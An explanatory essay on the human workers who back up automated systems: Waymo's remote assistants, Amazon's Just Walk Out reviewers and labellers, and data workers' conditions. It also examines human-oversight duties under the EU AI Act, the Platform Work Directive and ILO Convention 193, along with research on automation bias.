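Suppose a Waymo car reaches roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The software can't determine which lane they close, so it sends a request for help. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), an assistant sees live pictures from the car's outside cameras and a 3D model of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video. The assistant then confirms which lane is closed. In harder cases, they can tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it.

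The software compares the assistant's suggestion with what the sensors show and can follow, delay or reject it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car waited before taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. After answering a request, the assistant returns to a pool and may next help a different car.

Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about their remote staff. In its reply of 17 February 2026, Waymo said that its staff answer the average request from a car within seconds, and that the car's software resolves most requests itself before anyone replies. Some requests are as simple as checking whether a car is empty or clean.

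### Advice or remote driving?

Waymo says its assistants advise the car and never drive it. The difference matters because images from the car take time to reach them. The typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for Waymo's American centres and 250 for those abroad. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels about 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds, so someone steering from the Philippines would always see the road late. The delay matters less when an assistant tells the car which lane the cones close, because that answer stays correct for much longer.

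Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. It told Markey that its staff can take over a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a more limited tool that lets specially trained staff in the United States move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour. By February 2026 they had used it only in training. The tool probably has less use for now, because Waymo took its cars off US freeways in November after a ban in California (Digital Journal, *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban*, 2026).

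A remote assistant's advice can decide what a car does. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a query about whether the bus had "active signals". The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, reports that an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Six vehicles in all passed the bus, without a crash. Waymo had recalled its cars the previous month, after Texas officials said the cars had illegally passed school buses at least 19 times that school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

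Every company had assured Senator Markey that its system would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on the investigation, argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The safeguard probably works better when remote staff suggest a path than when they answer a factual question. Sensors can detect a cyclist in a suggested path, but the Austin car sent its question about the bus because the software couldn't answer it with confidence, so it had little to check the reply against.

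In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety specialist Koopman argues that giving a car a single extra input can be enough to make someone its driver. He suggests that while a Waymo car waits for help, it could count as a Level 2 vehicle, which a human must supervise, instead of a Level 4 one, which drives itself under set conditions. His argument is strongest in cases like the one in Austin, where the car set off after getting a wrong answer, and weaker when the software finds its own solution before anyone replies.

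Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance (Waymo, 2025). The auditors spent several days at one centre and confirmed that the work met a guideline that distinguishes assistance from driving. The audit is useful evidence about procedures, but the industry wrote the guideline, and meeting it doesn't show how often the assistants' answers are right.

### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

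About 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one assistant for every 43 cars, though some cars will be parked or charging. Keeping 70 people on duty day and night takes at least 294 people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and training.

The ratio doesn't show how much help the cars need. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene, and Waymo called the figure a trade secret. Waymo's cars make about 400,000 trips a week, or some 34 an hour for each assistant on duty. If every trip led to one 30-second request, each assistant would be busy for 17 minutes in the hour, so the staffing would be enough. The same staffing would also be consistent with a service that needed help on one trip in 20 and kept spare staff for emergencies.

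A team of this size can cope as long as the cars need help at different times. On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. For the first few hours they had no notable problems. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m.

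A queue can build up quickly. In an invented example, 70 assistants who each take 30 seconds per request can answer 140 requests a minute. With 100 requests a minute, hardly any car waits. If a power cut adds 60 more a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait more than two minutes. The stationary cars also hold up traffic, which may cause further requests.

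Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area that day. Not all of them were due to dark signals. The car eventually drove on by itself in over 96 per cent of cases, and staff or others had to retrieve the other cars. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about traffic lights that have lost power. It can also mark an area where the power is out, so that cars there need to ask for help less often. These changes are probably a better remedy than hiring more assistants, who would have little to do on most days. But they only cover a type of emergency Waymo has already seen.

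Remote staff also cannot do everything an emergency requires. After a shooting in Austin, a police officer got into a Waymo car and drove it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). NTSB investigators found that after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, an assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. The student reported minor injuries.

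Texas responded to robotaxis blocking emergency crews by requiring licences and emergency response plans, as EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported in June. There were no federal standards for remote assistance when Markey published his findings in March. He asked the road safety agency to investigate, and his office said he was working on a law to restrict the use of remote operators.

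### Licences, shifts and pay

About half of Waymo's assistants work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in two cities in the Philippines. Of the seven companies, only Waymo had staff overseas. The Philippine staff need a local driving licence, good English, a clean driving record and a negative drug test, and Waymo trains them in American road rules. A team based entirely in the United States handles collisions and talks to the police.

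Markey's office objects that half the workforce need not hold a US licence, and that the longer connection adds risk. The licence objection is reasonable, since an assistant may have to know what a flashing sign on an American bus means. The delay matters less, because an extra tenth of a second is small compared with the several seconds it takes to get an answer. The assistant who made the Austin mistake was in Michigan, so neither the longer connection nor a Philippine licence explains it.

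Before answering live requests, assistants attend lectures, watch colleagues, practise on recorded events and pass a test for each type of request. They retrain every six months. Supervisors measure how often assistants are right and how long they take. Anyone who makes a mistake immediately loses their certification and has to retrain before returning to live work. Waymo typically uses nine-hour shifts, such as 9 p.m. to 6 a.m., and bans personal phones from the operations floor.

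That rule quickly takes a careless assistant off duty, but it could also make assistants reluctant to report their own errors. Its effect depends largely on whether they are paid while they retrain, which Waymo doesn't say. Waymo says tired assistants can log out for a break and the system will give their tasks to someone else.

Waymo's own managers and "vendor partners" oversee the staff in the Philippines. In its letter, Waymo doesn't name these firms, explain who employs the American assistants or say what anybody earns. Markey asked 14 questions, none of them about pay. Without pay figures, outsiders can't tell whether Waymo uses the Philippines mainly for night cover, as a backup site or because labour is cheaper there.

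Other companies were more open about employment. Tesla's remote staff are its own employees and typically do seven and a half hours of active work per shift. Interiano (2026) says in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the driverless lorry company Aurora also employs its assistants directly and offers them bonuses and shares. They work 12-hour shifts, three days one week and four the next. Neither company disclosed wages.

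### What Amazon's staff in India did

Amazon's checkout-free system, Just Walk Out, links each shopper to a payment method, tracks which products they pick up or put back, and sends a receipt after they leave. In April 2024 Amazon said it was removing the system from its large American grocery shops. An older story then spread online, often as a claim that people in India had been watching shoppers live and adding up their bills.

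The story began with a May 2023 report in The Information, a technology publication. By its account, over 1,000 people in India were working on Just Walk Out in the middle of 2022, and their tasks included labelling footage and double-checking some transactions. The Information's *What's Behind Headlines About Amazon's 'Just Walk Out' Feature* (2024) criticised the viral version of the story for distorting this report. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* cites the original report's figure of about 700 human reviews needed per 1,000 sales, which was at least 14 times Amazon's target of 20 to 50.

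Amazon (2024) denied that its Just Walk Out system relied on reviewers "watching from afar". It said staff labelled real and computer-generated shopping data to improve the software, and didn't watch live video to produce receipts. In *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech* (Del Rey, 2024), Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, said Amazon had labelled a large share of visits when it was developing the bigger shops, but not while the receipts were being prepared. He thought 700 in 1,000 sounded high but didn't rule it out.

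These accounts differ less than the headlines suggested. People may have looked at most visits in 2022 even if most receipts didn't have to wait for them. But Amazon's written reply omits Kumar's statement that people verify a small share of receipts when the software's confidence is too low. For those sales, the staff do part of a cashier's job, even if they work from a recording. Amazon has never published the share, so the public can't tell how close it came to its target.

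Neither Amazon's reply nor Kumar's interview mentions pay or hours. Joan Kinyua of Kenya's Data Labelers Association gave WageIndicator a rare account of such work, though nothing links her work to Amazon. She said she watched videos of people in a supermarket and labelled how they put a product in the trolley or returned it to the shelf.

Kinyua believed this was for the same project as the smart cameras that 120 people in Madagascar monitored day and night from a shared house. Some of these workers received part of their pay in rice, beans and sugar, depending on their performance. If she is right, the company was collecting labels in Kenya to train a system while people in Madagascar did the work the system was meant to do. She also recalled that labelling tasks in general had become more detailed, so a job that once took two hours could take 20.

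### How corrections reduce the need for staff

Suppose a shopper picks up two yoghurts and leaves one behind the milk. The software calculates a 60 per cent chance that she took only one. If Amazon requires 90 per cent, a person watches the clip and confirms that she took one, which corrects her receipt. The clip and the answer also become a labelled example. After training on many such examples, the software might calculate a 95 per cent chance for the next misplaced yoghurt, and nobody would have to check the clip.

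Kumar said that Amazon also labels visits just above the threshold, to find out what would have made the software more confident. OpenAI chose passages for its abuse filter in much the same way.

A question from a Waymo car could become a training example in the same way, with the camera images as the input and the assistant's answer as the label. Waymo records every exchange but doesn't say in its letter that it trains on the answers. Aurora says it reviews recorded sessions to improve its product. Either company would have to check the answers before training on them. Otherwise, the mistaken "No" about the school bus would teach the software to repeat the error.

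Remote staff who answer requests well may therefore help to make their own jobs unnecessary, but how quickly is unknown. Waymo says better software has "materially reduced" requests per mile and expects the improvement to continue, but it gives no figure for any year. The only public figure for Amazon is the one from 2022, which may combine receipt checks with labelling for training.

A fleet that makes fewer requests per mile may still need as many remote staff, because it may also drive more miles. If requests per mile halve while mileage triples, total requests rise by 50 per cent. Cars also meet new problems in new places. By August 2026 Waymo was expanding to 15 American cities, and its cars kept meeting situations they had no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

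An Amazon spokesman told Del Rey that the company would have had to retrain Just Walk Out significantly to handle new layouts and products in its grocery shops. Amazon has since decided to close its own Go and Fresh shops, but the system runs in more than 360 locations owned by others, up from about 140 in 2024. Kumar said that even where the software rarely needs help, it "can't audit itself", so people still have to check a sample of its work.

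## What European and international law requires for human overseers

Waymo and Amazon largely decide for themselves how many people check their systems and how long each check may take. European law restricts those decisions for some other systems, and a new international treaty could do so elsewhere. Both cover overseers, the people a company assigns to watch an automated system and correct or stop it.

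### The AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software that sorts job applications, scores borrowers or assigns work according to people's behaviour. Some rules apply to the provider, which develops the system, and others to the deployer, which uses it.

Article 14 requires a provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice malfunctions and interpret its output. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" that output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The provider must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.

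Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The list doesn't include time, and although a lawyer could argue that time is a form of support, the same article leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources. The Act sets a minimum number of overseers only for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd to a list of suspects. In most cases, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

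Regulators can fine companies that breach these duties up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. For large companies, the higher of the two limits applies. The duties exist mainly to protect people the system might harm, such as job applicants. Overseers can complain to a regulator, but the Act gives them no individual right to more time.

Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the law postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, those that aren't part of a regulated product such as a medical device. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* says the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain both articles.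 The National Law Review lists employment among the uses affected.

The AI Act does little for most of the workers described in earlier sections. It treats labelling as a matter of data quality and has no rules on labellers' pay or hours. Content moderation isn't on the Act's high-risk list, but the Digital Services Act requires qualified staff to supervise platforms' decisions on users' complaints about removed posts.

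### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2831) covers couriers and taxi drivers who work through apps. It also covers online work if a platform organises it for clients and uses automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Outlier appears to meet both conditions.

Under Article 5, if the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls a worker, a court must presume that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. A platform that captures a worker's screen every minute would probably have to rebut this presumption, though national law defines control. The presumption doesn't automatically extend to tax or social security cases. For contracts that already existed on 2 December 2026, it applies only from that date.

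Workers hired through an intermediary must get the same protection as those who deal with the platform directly. Where appropriate, governments must make both the platform and the intermediary liable, so that a worker can claim from either. The Kenyan moderators have spent years in court trying to establish that kind of liability.

Article 10 requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years, how automated decisions affect their workers, and to have enough staff to do it. These overseers must have the competence, training and authority to overrule the software. Only a human may decide to suspend a worker or close an account, and Article 11 entitles the worker to written reasons. If Kenya had had such a law in March 2024, the labellers who lost access to Remotasks could have demanded an explanation from someone authorised to discuss the decision.

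Overseers get "protection from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" for doing this work. A platform can't lawfully fire an employee because she reinstated 50 couriers whom the software had flagged as cheats. But it might say it fired her for being slow, and a court would then have to decide whether the real reason was that she checked carefully.

The AI Act has no equivalent. According to another article in the National Law Review, both laws require human oversight and demand almost the same qualities of overseers. But a recruiter who keeps overruling hiring software has only ordinary employment law to rely on if her manager objects. EU whistleblower rules protect her for reporting a breach of the AI Act, but not for rejecting the software's recommendations, which is part of her job.

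The directive requires governments to pass national laws, and most missed the deadline of 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026), which draws on a survey by the news site EUobserver. EUobserver's reporter Stawiska (2026) adds in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that unions fear some governments will weaken existing protections. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status.

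The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) reported in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that eight countries had not yet published a draft law. Germany is one of them. Its government is considering whether to make platforms employ workers directly instead of through subcontractors, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments for such delays, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for its delay on the whistleblower rules.

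If a country has missed the deadline for putting the directive into national law, workers there generally can't enforce it against a private company, though judges should interpret existing national law in line with it where they can. An Outlier worker in Lithuania may therefore have rights this month that someone doing the same tasks in Germany lacks.

Data workers outside the EU gain no rights from the directive, even if the platform is based in the EU, because it covers only work performed in the Union. It does apply to platforms based elsewhere, so a company in San Francisco has duties to an annotator in Milan. The GDPR applies more widely, and helped moderators in Africa to get copies of their contracts. A platform might change its software for everybody rather than run two versions, but it could also send more tasks to countries where the directive doesn't apply.

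### The international convention

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, adopted a treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls it the first global treaty with binding labour standards for gig work. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions (European Public Law Organization, 2026).

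The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (No. 193, 2026) applies to platform work done online or in a particular place, whatever the worker's employment status. Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the kinds the Convention covers. After consulting employers and unions, a government may still exclude "limited categories" of workers or platforms where serious problems arise. It must explain why and, where practicable, extend the protection to the excluded groups over time.

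The convention's pay rules are much stronger for employees than for contractors. A country that ratifies it must ensure that platform employees earn at least the minimum wage, if the country has one. For everyone else, the country must only "give consideration" to doing so. A contractor paid 25 cents a task could therefore remain on that rate after ratification unless a court reclassified them as an employee.

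The rules on automated decisions are also weaker than the EU's. Workers can ask for a written explanation of decisions that significantly harm their access to work, and for a review when a platform withholds pay or closes an account. Governments must ensure "appropriate human involvement", but the convention doesn't define the phrase. Nor does it require the person involved to have any training or authority, or protect their job. *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*, by the law firm Littler, reports that delegates fought hard over these provisions, partly because some thought technological standards were outside the ILO's mandate.

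One article gives workers the right to leave a situation that they reasonably believe puts their life or health in "imminent and serious danger". A moderator could invoke it to stop reviewing violent videos, but would have difficulty showing that the danger was imminent, because psychological harm often builds up over months.

The convention could do more than the EU directive for workers in Kenya or the Philippines, because each country applies it to people working in its own territory. The law of the place where the work is done also applies by default, though contracts and other laws can change that. But much data work takes place in outsourcing firms that may not count as platforms. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights* describes this kind of gap, in which similar software controls two workers but only the one on a platform gets the safeguards.

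The convention isn't in force. Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026) explains that it binds only countries that ratify it. It takes effect a year after the first two ratifications, and no country is known to have ratified it by early December 2026. If two countries ratified it this month, it would take effect in December 2027. Unions in Mauritius met the labour minister in September to press for ratification, according to *Mauritius*, a report by BWI, an international federation of construction unions.

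### Checking sixty applicants an hour

Marta is a hypothetical employee of a German retailer. Software reads job applications and recommends whom to interview, and Marta approves or overrules each recommendation. Her target is 60 reviews an hour.

A two-page CV of 600 words takes about two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute, so Marta can't read every one. If she relies on the software's summary instead, she will miss anything it omits. She could spend five minutes on each of six difficult applications, which would leave 33 seconds for each of the other 54. That is sensible if she can tell which six need attention, but a wrong rejection may look ordinary.

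Marta's target also limits how many mistakes she can correct. Suppose she takes 30 seconds to approve a recommendation and four minutes to overrule one, because she has to read the CV and write down her reasons. She can then overrule at most eight an hour without missing her target. If the software gets 12 in every 60 wrong, at least four of those errors will stand, even if she spots them all.

She may have all the authority that Article 26 demands on paper, but her actual authority depends on whether her manager must approve each reversal and whether a high number of reversals counts against her at her annual review. Her employer could train her on automation bias and give her a button marked "overrule", and still leave her unable to do the job. A regulator could reasonably find that the employer hadn't given her the "necessary support", but no regulator can apply Article 26 to the retailer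 until December 2027.

The GDPR already gives applicants the right, with some exceptions, not to have a computer alone make decisions that significantly affect them. European data protection regulators have advised that token human involvement isn't enough, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A rejected applicant could make a similar argument about recommendations that Marta approves 98 per cent of the time.

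So the applicant can challenge the speed of the checks, but Marta has no comparable right to slow down. If she reviewed couriers' suspended accounts for a delivery platform in Italy, the Platform Work Directive would protect her from dismissal for overruling the software. The retailer isn't a labour platform, so neither the directive nor the ILO convention applies to her.

### How often people catch the software's mistakes

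More time might not be enough, because people often follow bad advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. Without AI, or with AI that showed no racial preference, they chose candidates from each racial group at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, in up to 90 per cent of cases. Some followed the AI's bias even though they thought its recommendations were poor.

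*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one programmed to be fair. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to overrule the system. The fair AI led to less biased choices, which suggests that fixing the software may achieve more than adding someone to check it.

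Training isn't a complete remedy either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken 20 hours of training in using AI. Half of them received AI advice with deliberate mistakes in three of six cases. Their diagnostic reasoning scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the doctors whose advice had no deliberate mistakes.

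The researchers controlled the mistakes in these experiments, so the results don't show how often overseers fail at work. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, but they tended to do better together on tasks where people alone outperformed the AI. On that evidence, Marta could be useful if she has knowledge the software lacks, such as what an unusual foreign qualification is worth.

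### Whether the duties shift blame to staff

If overseers regularly miss mistakes, a law that requires human oversight may mainly provide someone to blame. Elish (2019) called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person nearest the machine takes the blame instead of the company that designed the arrangement.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for failing to guard against inattention, which is predictable when someone has to watch a machine that rarely needs help. Uber had earlier removed the second employee from its test cars.

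Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argues more broadly that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies require, and that having a human involved makes faulty software look acceptable. Marta's employer could similarly assure customers that a human reviews every application, then point to her approval in the records when somebody discovers that the software rejected older women. Green would require a government agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm.

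Those who defend the duties answer that the law binds the company, which breaks it by designing the job badly. The AI Act fines providers and deployers, not an employee who misses an error. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) argues that effective overseers need the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. At 60 applications an hour, Marta lacks access to the information, and she may also lack the power to change the outcome if a manager can reverse her decisions. She could cite both failures as evidence against her employer under Article 26.

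That answer works only if regulators examine how the employer organises the job. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), who generally want oversight to succeed, point out that the Act makes providers responsible for awareness of automation bias, although deployers control some of its causes, including working conditions. They want the technical standards that accompany the Act to reflect research on how people use AI, and to hold both provider and deployer responsible. The critics are right about a job like Marta's, but without a duty to appoint an overseer, an applicant whom the software wrongly rejected might find nobody with the power to reverse the decision.

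The retailer could test Marta's checks by mixing 100 recommendations it knows are wrong into her queue, 50 while she works at her usual pace and 50 while she has four minutes for each. If she caught 15 of the first 50 and 35 of the second, the target would explain much of the failure. The retailer would then need four times as many people to check the same number of applications, or software that made fewer mistakes.
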